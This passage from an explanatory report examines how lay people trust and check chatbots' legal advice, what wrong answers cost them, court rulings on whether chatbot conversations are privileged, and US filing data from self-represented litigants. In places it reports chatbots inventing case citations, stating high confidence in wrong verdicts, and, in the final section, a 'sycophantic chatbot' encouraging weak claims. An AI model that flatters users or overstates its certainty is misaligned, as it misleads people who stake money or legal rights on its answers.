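- being able to check it

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The renter knows that a chatbot wrote her answer because she asked it herself, so she doesn't need to recognise machine text. That ability matters more to someone whose letting agent passes on a chatbot's advice without saying where it came from. The renter probably can't judge the advice by reading it, because nothing in it looks wrong, but she could check it against the government's guidance in a few minutes if she thought to.

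### How many people use and trust the advice

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people, which the law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 respondents who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3 per cent) had used a chatbot for help with it.

More people trust LLMs for legal information than use them for it. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. On legal matters, 69.0 per cent trusted information from LLMs at least somewhat and 18.7 per cent trusted it very much. Respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more. They came from an online panel, so they probably use chatbots more than most people do. People who somewhat trust an answer may also still check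 it. But as Enock and Margetts point out, people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, has more direct evidence that non-experts act on the advice. Of more than 900 participants, 21 per cent had used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those considered the advice credible and used it to take action. However, "action" could mean anything from sending a polite email to filing a claim, and the advice may often have been right.

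### Three experiments with lawyers' and ChatGPT's advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments on lay people's trust in legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about UK law inspired by real posts on a Reddit forum, six each on traffic, planning and property. ChatGPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, and so did one of three lawyers who specialised in these areas. The participants, all adults living in the UK, each saw all 18 questions, half with ChatGPT's answer and half with a lawyer's.

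In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. In the first experiment, half of the participants were told who had written each answer and half were not. The second experiment repeated the version without this information, with new participants.

| | Participants | ChatGPT's advice (mean) | Lawyers' advice (mean) | Effect size |
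|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Participants who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice, but by half a point or less on a nine-point scale. Every average is well above the midpoint, so participants felt fairly confident acting on almost any advice they read, which may matter more than their preference for ChatGPT's.

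Naming the source did not make people wary of ChatGPT. Its average was 0.19 points higher in the group that knew the source, and the lawyers' average was 0.56 points higher. However, the groups were made up of different people, and the statistical evidence that naming the source changed the preference is weak.

In the third experiment, 110 new participants rated how likely it was that an LLM or a lawyer had written each answer. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

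Schneiders and colleagues suggest that style explains the preference for ChatGPT. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but harder to read, scoring 72 to their 57 on a scale where higher means more difficult. Participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, told Lawyers Weekly (*People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*) that people may like both the conciseness and the apparent sophistication. The experiments did not test this explanation. The lawyers' hedging could also play a part. One lawyer offered a tenant with a dog two possible arguments but called the first "a hard argument to make". That caveat is useful, but it gives a reader less confidence to act.

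### What the experiments did not test

Nobody assessed whether the answers were correct, so the experiments can't show whether people spot wrong advice. Preferring ChatGPT's text is not a mistake in itself. The law professors in the Stanford study also preferred an LLM's answers to their colleagues' when they didn't know the source.

In one of the published examples, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which concern its height and not its colour or material. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. The averages don't show which of these two answers participants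 preferred.

ChatGPT-4o is also an old model. Current models may answer the same questions better, and their style may be more or less persuasive.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had an LLM answer questions from a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians sorted the LLM's answers into high and low accuracy. About 100 members of the public then rated the LLM's and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They considered the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy advice even when it was potentially harmful.

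This is more relevant to legal advice, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians had only doubted, and some of the doctors' posts were hasty and full of typing errors. The LLM was also an early one.

A better test would be to plant known errors in legal advice and count how many people act on them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used this design for other tasks. It inserted plausible false information into a chatbot's answers, also gave participants a search engine, and measured how much of the false information ended up in their work. There seems to be no published equivalent for legal advice.

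### Knowing when to check

People tend to overestimate how well they have done with a chatbot's help. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study of ChatGPT users in which participants who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that participants thought they had answered about 17 of 20 questions correctly, but they averaged about 13. ChatGPT improved their scores, but they had a poor sense of which answers were still wrong.

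Experience may teach people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never come across one rated it at 2.8. The survey can't show that the bad experiences caused the checking, since students who check more will also find more invented citations. The renter has less chance to learn this way than a law student, because she may end a tenancy only once in several years. If she wrongly believes she is stuck and stays until June, she may never find out that she could have left.

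Rewards and feedback help too. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Wharton School experiment in which participants deferred to faulty AI less often, though they still sometimes did, when they got cash for correct answers and learned after each answer whether it was right. With £7,200 at stake, the renter has plenty of incentive to check, but she gets no feedback until it is too late.

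### Does "consult a lawyer" work as a safeguard?

Chatbots often end legal answers by telling the user to see a lawyer. All three ChatGPT answers that Schneiders and colleagues print recommend getting professional advice or help from a charity. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a participant who reported feeling confident acting on the advice may have meant that they would call a solicitor.

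*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* tested whether warnings reduce people's trust in and reliance on a chatbot's legal advice. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One saw no message, three saw a weak, medium or strong warning modelled on those in real chatbots, and one saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. Everyone then read a legal scenario, asked a chatbot about it and rated the advice. None of the warnings significantly reduced trust or reliance. The stronger ones had a modest effect that could have been due to chance, but with fewer than about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

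*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that moving a disclaimer or making it bold did not significantly change how much it influenced readers. Some readers took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 52 participants and no legal questions, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

More specific warnings may work better. In a Boston University experiment that Scientific American also describes, researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them, but the one about maths had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted AI with maths and because they were short of time.

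A general disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it does not help the renter tell which answers to doubt. A specific warning, such as "This does not apply if your landlord lives in the property", would be more useful because she would know at once whether it concerned her, without paying anyone. But a chatbot can only give that warning if it identifies the relevant exception. Users also cannot count on being told to see a lawyer, since the audit of 23 models found that newer ones give this advice less often in high-stakes matters.

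### Sources, explanations and stated confidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of an answer affects whether people accept it. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult trivia questions with correct or wrong answers from a fictional chatbot. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

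| Form of the answer | Accepted it when correct | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones when no explanation or sources were given. The comparison between rows is more informative, and shows that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones.

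Chatbots nearly always explain their legal answers, so the rows with explanations are the closest to what the renter sees. In those rows, participants accepted 82.8 per cent of wrong answers without sources and 76.9 per cent with them. One reason the drop was so small is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants got 60.1 per cent of questions right when they opened one and 49.2 per cent when they didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful in general. Sources can also raise the confidence of people who don't read them. Even when the chatbot's answer was wrong and had no explanation, participants were more confident in their own final answer if the chatbot's included links.

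The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and easy to read. Legal sources are harder to read, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that a model may misrepresent what it cites. A link to a real statute will not help the renter unless she finds the right section and understands it.

Participants also noticed some contradictions. They accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. If she read carefully, the renter could similarly notice, even without legal training, that an answer required two months' notice but gave a leaving date six weeks away.

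A non-expert could also ask the chatbot how sure it is. In early 2026, John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 scenarios on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or more in 31.7 per cent of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0 per cent and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7 per cent. The prompt told the models to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated the scores. Even so, a 9 from one chatbot can mean something quite different from a 9 from another, and the user can't tell this from the number.

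### Which errors a non-expert can catch

Besides judging whether an answer sounds right, non-experts can look up its citations, ask a second chatbot or read official guidance. The table lists what each of these checks should catch if someone does it properly. No experiment has measured how well non-experts do these checks on legal advice.

| Error | Looking up the citation | Asking a second chatbot | Reading official guidance |
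|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Real case misdescribed | Only by reading the decision | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it states the rule |
| Law no longer in force | Rarely, because the source is real | Sometimes, but both may have learned the old law | Usually, if the page is current |
| Law of another place | Usually, if the source names the place | Usually, if the user names the place | Usually |
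| Missing exception or deadline | Rarely | Sometimes | Often, for common problems |
| Fact the user left out | No | Only if it asks | Often, if the page lists who the rule covers |
| Bad strategy | No | Sometimes | Rarely |

A second chatbot is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the user then knows to check the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because chatbots can make the same error. On ten scenarios about a 2018 change in Indian law, ChatGPT was right 70 per cent of the time, Perplexity 60 per cent and Meta AI 50 per cent. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only 6 per cent of the time. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, that figure would be 30 per cent. John and colleagues suspect that decades of older judgments bias models towards the old rule, which would make their errors coincide.

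Checking official guidance would have revealed both of the renter's problems, the end date that no longer applies and the landlord who lives in the house. But this check works because ending a tenancy is a common problem that the government has explained in plain English. Someone with an unusual dispute over a business contract may find no such guidance.

Non-experts can find many errors in legal advice from a language model if they check, so the premise that they cannot detect errors is too strong. But they often don't check, and they may miss a bad strategy or an obscure exception even after making every check they know how to make.

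### Judging a human lawyer

Most clients can't judge a lawyer's advice either. If the renter paid a solicitor to read her agreement, she would be no better able to tell whether the answer was right, so her inability to judge legal advice isn't by itself a reason to prefer a lawyer to a chatbot.

Clients rely instead on the rules that lawyers work under. A lawyer has to qualify, can lose the right to practise, and may have to pay compensation for careless advice. Schneiders and colleagues note that these risks make lawyers cautious and inclined to give both sides of an argument. Clients still can't tell from these rules whether a particular piece of advice is correct, but lawyers have a reason to avoid errors, and clients can hold them responsible if they make one.

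For chatbots, the closest substitute is probably published test results. The renter can learn from them that one model does better than another on average, but a test covers only certain questions and one version of a model, which the company may since have replaced.

The comparison is less favourable to human advisers who are not lawyers. In England and Wales anyone can give legal advice, so the renter might otherwise ask a friend or an unregulated adviser with no licence or insurance. She would still have to judge the answer herself, as she does with a chatbot, and the friend may not point her to a page where she could check it.

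## What a wrong answer costs the person who relies on it

If a chatbot convinces the renter that she has to stay until June, she could pay £7,200 more in rent than she owes, and no court will ever hear about it. Oscar Brownfield, who was suing an Oklahoma school district without a lawyer, made a much more public mistake by filing an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000 and a judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). He had already spent $1,800 on a course about hallucination and ethical AI. His claim survived, and in April 2026 he was preparing for trial.

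### Six kinds of harm

The table ranks six harms that can follow from wrong legal advice, most serious first. The order is a judgement about how much people can lose, whether they can get it back and whether they would find out. No study seems to have measured this.

| Harm | What it can cost | Can the person undo it? | Would they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed deadline | The whole claim or defence | Seldom, unless a court allows more time | Usually, but too late |
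| A valid claim abandoned | The whole value of the claim | Only until the deadline passes | Often never |
| An admission or a bad settlement | Part or all of the claim | Seldom, after signing | Often never |
| Lost confidentiality | Nothing, or the fact that decides the case | No, once the other side has read it | Only if the other side asks for the conversations |
| A hopeless claim pursued | Time, fees and sometimes the other side's costs | Largely, by withdrawing early | Yes, when it fails |
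| A costs order or sanction | Money, and occasionally the whole case | Sometimes, on appeal | Always |

A missed deadline is the most serious consequence because it can end a strong claim at once. Someone who abandons a valid claim loses just as much, but can change their mind until the deadline passes. A tenant who reads in a chatbot's wrong answer that her landlord can keep her deposit will probably blame the law for her loss, not the chatbot, so she may never have a reason to reconsider.

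Settlements are hard to undo because their purpose is to end the dispute. When Graciela Dela Torre had second thoughts about hers, the judge refused to reopen the case. Admissions can be just as hard to take back. If a tenant follows a chatbot's suggestion to apologise in writing for a damaged carpet, her letter gives the landlord evidence against her, even if the carpet was worn out when she moved in.

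Which wrong answers do the most harm depends on where the case is brought. Advice to bring a hopeless claim does limited damage where each side pays its own lawyers, as in most US cases. In larger civil cases in England, the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, so a person who brings a hopeless claim can lose more money than they hoped to win.

### Khan v Aldi

Sadnan Khan's case in Australia shows how a hopeless claim can lead to a costs order. He started work at Aldi on 29 September 2025, according to Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Aldi Pty Ltd*, and the supermarket told him on 26 March 2026 that it was dismissing him. Employees of larger companies must complete six months of employment before they can claim unfair dismissal. Khan was three days short, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* explains. On the evening of 26 March,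 he lodged an AI-generated application with the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal.

Two days later the Commission told Khan that he had not worked at Aldi long enough. Deputy President Michael Easton wrote to him twice to explain that the claim lacked merit, and advised him to drop it or risk paying Aldi's costs, according to CCIWA's *FWC makes stance on AI use in claims*. Khan sent two more AI-generated submissions, which argued about the wrong date. The rule depends on when the employer gives notice, not when the dismissal takes effect. He conceded the point at a hearing in August, more than four months after applying, and discontinued the claim.

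Each side in an unfair dismissal case normally pays its own costs, but on 19 August 2026 Easton ordered Khan to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's costs, as HRD's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* reports. The sum covered preparing for and attending a hearing that should never have taken place. Easton's reason, quoted in HRD's *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim ordered to pay*, was that Khan's "unreasonable conduct caused his former employer to incur those costs unnecessarily". Neilson's *AI dependence results in ‘very rare’ costs order for fired ALDI employee* (2026) reports that Easton also criticised him for failing to "cut his losses when he had the chance". Khan had to pay because he carried on after the warnings, not simply because he had used AI.

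It is unclear how much of this loss the AI caused. Khan had no valid unfair dismissal claim, and people filed hopeless claims long before chatbots existed. If he had withdrawn after the Commission's first message, the wrong answer would have wasted little more than an evening of his time.

LawY, a legal AI company, points out that the problem with his material was its relevance, so searching for invented citations would not have helped him. He also had a free expert opinion, because the official in charge of his case had told him twice in writing that the claim would fail.

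The case therefore suggests that expert review, even when it gives the correct answer, prevents the harm only if the user believes the expert over the chatbot. The user is less likely to do so if the chatbot will draft a confident reply to any letter they paste in.

### What court records leave out

Khan's case led to a published decision only because he persisted. Someone who believed the Commission's first message and withdrew would not appear in the published decisions, nor would someone with seven months' service who never applied because a chatbot wrongly told them they needed a year.

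The best-known record of AI errors in court is Damien Charlotin's international database. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. Charlotin does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and a case like Khan's, with no fabricated citation, could easily be left out.

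Charlotin had identified 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill, which sells legal AI tools, the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The total grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions he found later.

A separate Australian database listed 295 cases up to 30 September 2026, and 81 per cent of them involved people representing themselves.

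An error appears in a record of court decisions only if it gets into a case, someone notices it, and a judge writes about it. Suppose chatbots mislead 1,000 tenants, telling half of them that they have no claim when they do, and the other half that they have a claim when they don't. If a tenth of the second group go to court, and judges mention the AI in a tenth of those cases, the record will contain five cases, all brought by tenants who had no claim. It will not include the 500 valid claims that the other tenants gave up.

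Neither database can show how often chatbots give wrong legal answers, because that would require knowing how many answers people received in total. The figure of 81 per cent, which corresponds to about 239 cases and leaves 56 others, does not show that self-represented litigants make more errors than lawyers. Two invented examples fit these counts equally well. If self-represented litigants had filed 9,000 AI-assisted documents and lawyers 1,000, the error rates would be 2.7 per cent for the litigants and 5.6 per cent for the lawyers. If each group had filed 5,000, the rates would be 4.8 and 1.1 per cent.

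A database may record the outcome of a case without showing how much harm the error did. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, one of the earliest entries in Charlotin's database, a self-represented litigant in Maine cited two invented cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay fees and costs. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal court found that the authorities cited by a self-represented man did not exist. It also found no merit in his appeal, so he would probably have lost anyway, and it imposed no penalty.

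Databases of errors also leave out the people AI helped. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* mentions a university lecturer who used AI to win a case against his employer's lawyers.

### When the other side can read the conversation

In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, but legal privilege is an exception. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. If a tenant tells her lawyer that she damaged the carpet, her landlord cannot demand the notes of that conversation. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. It is weaker than privilege because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material.

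A conversation with a chatbot does not become privileged just because the user shares the same facts they would give a lawyer and gets similar answers. The leading decision is *United States v. Heppner* (2026), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. He had used it to work out possible defences after learning that he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do this.

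Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to decide the point.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Rakoff considered this a closer question.

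On the third point, Rakoff relied partly on Claude's disclaimer. When the government asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This answer helped the prosecution, even though such disclaimers do little to stop users from relying on chatbots.

The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. The work-product doctrine did not protect them either, because his lawyers had not requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege over it. A client who pastes a solicitor's letter into a public chatbot for a summary could face a similar argument.

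### Why self-represented litigants have done better

Rakoff announced his ruling on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. On the day of the announcement, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case, and the companies she was suing demanded all documents about her use of AI. Patti refused the demand. He held that the work-product doctrine protected the documents, and that Warner would lose this protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He reasoned that using ChatGPT was not such a disclosure, because such programs are "tools, not persons".

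In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Colorado explained why a self-represented litigant can get a different result from Heppner. Heppner's case was criminal, while the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by either a party or the party's lawyer. Heppner had also acted separately from his lawyers, which a self-represented litigant cannot do because they are both the party and the advocate.

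Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, who decided *Morgan*, also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. She reasoned that almost all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people do not give up all confidentiality by having a Gmail account. But Archie Morgan seemed to have given an AI tool some of his opponent's confidential information, so she required him to name the tool. She also barred him from putting such information into mainstream chatbots.

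In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a case in the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, the plaintiffs sought the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a self-represented defendant, from OpenAI. Judge Rhonda Fischer followed *Morgan* and cancelled their demand. In the same decision, she denied a separate application by Recchio because he had not filed proof that he had delivered the papers as the court required.

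Two other decisions from June 2026 show that having a lawyer does not fully explain the difference between these results. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a man in a dispute over a $2 million loan had his girlfriend put the documents into ChatGPT without his lawyer's involvement. A Massachusetts judge refused protection, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Work product privilege doesn’t protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026). But in *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman whose company had lawyers. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the Texas rule expressly covers material that a party prepares for litigation.

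| Case | Who used the chatbot | Did that side have a lawyer? | Did the court protect the conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant | Yes | No |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff | No | Yes, but not the name of the tool |
| *Tate Group* | A principal of the plaintiff company | Yes | Yes, but not the documents he had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini* | Defendant | No | Yes |
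| *Shealy* | Plaintiff's girlfriend | Yes | No |

The four favourable decisions rest on the work-product doctrine, not attorney-client privilege. *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the recent rulings as narrow and mostly from trial courts, so appeal courts may rule differently.

The work-product doctrine protects only material prepared for litigation, and New York's version requires that litigation be the sole purpose. Many people ask a chatbot about a problem long before they expect a lawsuit, and they may say things they would not say later. A renter who asks whether she can end her lease early is planning a move, so under a rule like New York's she would struggle to keep the conversation from her landlord. English courts have their own rules on privilege and are not bound by the US decisions.

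Some information loses its value once it is no longer secret, even if nobody sues over the conversation that revealed it. Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim* describes a self-represented woman who accused OpenAI of taking ideas she had developed while using its AI tool. A federal court dismissed her trade secret claim in January 2026. Such a claim requires reasonable measures to keep the ideas secret, and the court held that she had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential.

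### Harm from a correct answer

Lost confidentiality differs from the other five harms because it depends on what the user typed, so it can happen even when the chatbot's answer is correct. A tenant who writes "I know I broke the boiler, but can he prove it?" may get an accurate reply and still create a record that her landlord could use. Lawyers for employers have started asking for workers' prompts for this reason. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the account of a dispute a worker first gives a chatbot may differ from the version in the court papers.

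More accurate models would not remove this risk. Having a lawyer check the answer afterwards doesn't help either, because under *Heppner*, giving a conversation to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Asking the lawyer first may help. Judge Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, and privilege could then have covered the conversations.

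A chatbot needs the relevant facts to give good advice, but each fact that a person without a lawyer discloses to it may later reach the other side. The renter can reduce this risk by asking which facts would change the answer, without typing in her own.

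## Whether unsupervised advice is better than no advice

If the renter can spare £240 for an hour with a solicitor, she should probably spend it, because she stands to lose £7,200. But many people with legal problems don't have £240 or can't find a lawyer to take their case. If they can't act on a chatbot's answer until a lawyer has checked it, they are left with a web search, a friend or their own reading of the agreement, and no lawyer checks those either.

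The most serious objection to a general requirement of expert review is to the argument's sixth premise, that going without a chatbot's advice is no worse than acting on it unreviewed. Critics who make this objection still accept that chatbots make errors and that people act on them.

### How many people go without legal help

Low-income Americans got no legal help, or some but not enough, for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). Its earlier report, *The Justice Gap* (2017), put the figure at 86 per cent. The corporation is the largest US funder of civil legal aid, so it has a reason to emphasise the need. Still, 53 per cent of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford.

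Free legal help doesn't meet the need. The Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network's *LSC Releases New Report* states that the organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) turn away 49 per cent of requests and fully resolve 56 per cent of the problems they take on. They therefore fully resolve about 29 of every 100 problems people bring to them. Most problems never reached them, because people sought help for only a quarter of the problems that affected them substantially.

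The Legal Services Board surveyed 17,688 people in England and Wales in 2023. New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024) reports that almost a third of adults with a legal issue in the previous four years, or more than 22 per cent of the whole population, had not had it adequately resolved. People had also become less likely to seek professional help since 2019, according to Legal Futures' *People becoming less likely to seek professional help with legal issues*. Chatbots probably had little to do with that decline, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, but they could add to it if people consult them instead of a free adviser.

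### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A wrong answer does no extra harm if the user would have been in the same position without it. Suppose the renter has read the clause and assumed that she must stay until June. If a chatbot wrongly confirms this, she is no worse off than before she asked, unless the answer stops her from asking someone else. If it gives the right answer, she can save £7,200.

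A chatbot can leave a renter worse off than no advice would if it wrongly tells her that she can move out without owing more rent. If her landlord lives in the house, she might move out and still owe rent on the room. Without the chatbot, she would have stayed and had the use of the room she was paying for.

The comparison can be put in a formula. Let *G* be what someone gains by acting on a right answer and *L* what they lose by acting on a wrong one, both compared with getting no advice. If *q* is the chance that the answer is right, acting on it is better on average when

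*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenant could recover a £1,200 deposit and that a failed claim would cost her £200. A chatbot's advice to claim is worth following if it has more than a 14 per cent chance of being right. Suppose it also tells her to stop paying rent until the landlord does £600 of repairs. If that advice is wrong, she could lose her home, at a cost of £12,000, so it would need more than a 95 per cent chance of being right. A chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time could therefore help with the first problem and do harm with the second.

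According to Thomson Reuters, Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University asks what error rate is acceptable in tools for vulnerable people. If the formula is right, there is no single acceptable rate. The acceptable rate also depends on what the person can afford to lose, because someone with £200 in the bank may sensibly refuse a bet that pays off on average.

The formula most favours using a chatbot when doing nothing is dangerous. Someone who ignores a debt claim will usually lose by default, so an imperfect defence may do little harm compared with not responding. A person considering suing, however, can usually stay out of court without losing anything more. The best data on self-represented people and AI concern this second group.

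### Self-representation in US federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11 per cent of filings for almost two decades, but their share reached 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025.

| Cases with a self-represented party | Before generative AI | After |
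|---|---|---|
| New cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The outcomes cover only cases that ended within 180 days. Docket entries are the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, responses and orders. The total number per court from these cases rose by 158 per cent because there were more cases and each produced more entries.

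Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was largest in areas where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent in specialist areas such as patents. This is what one would expect if chatbots had made complaints easier to write, since a patent case also needs expert evidence and months of argument.

More people got something, although the outcomes look discouraging as percentages. Settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Whether the new plaintiffs were better off as a group depends on how much the settlements were worth, which the court data don't include. The filing fee is $405, so if 23 out of 100 plaintiffs settle and nobody else recovers anything, an average settlement of about $1,760 would cover everyone's filing fees but wouldn't compensate them for their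 time.

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, before ChatGPT existed, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A low success rate today is therefore poor evidence that chatbots made their results worse.

### Complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings. The share brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to an average of 16.94 per cent over the almost three years after it, reaching 22.30 per cent in the last quarter of the data. Shah and Levy's 16.8 per cent is for a single year, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Both studies also use the same government records, so they don't independently confirm each other.

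Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints that seemed AI-written with others. He had no record of who used a chatbot, so he looked for three signs in the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers: sentences of similar length, words that models favour, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints that showed all three strongly. Some of these were from before ChatGPT, so he counted only the increase in the share flagged, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely instead of on a court form.

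| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law but fared worse. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). The win rates are very weak evidence, because the 6.4 per cent is three wins out of 47 judgments, and one more win would have put the flagged complaints slightly ahead. There is no sign that AI improved the win rate, but the sample is too small to rule out a gain or a loss.

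The dismissal rates don't show that AI made any particular person's case worse either. Weaker cases may now reach the courts, which would raise the rate even if chatbots improved every complaint. Suppose 100 people sue without AI and judges dismiss 54 of the cases. With AI, the same people write better complaints and judges dismiss only 50. But 50 more people with weaker cases also sue, and judges dismiss 40 of theirs. The overall rate rises from 54 to 60 per cent, although the original group did better and ten of the new plaintiffs got past dismissal.

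Cohen-Sasson considers this a plausible explanation. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he said that the work of writing a complaint used to act as a "friction filter" that kept weak cases out. A lawyer might also have warned the plaintiff off, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may encourage them. Or chatbots may add citations but not the facts that make a claim plausible. His data can't separate these explanations, and many recent cases were still pending when he did the analysis.

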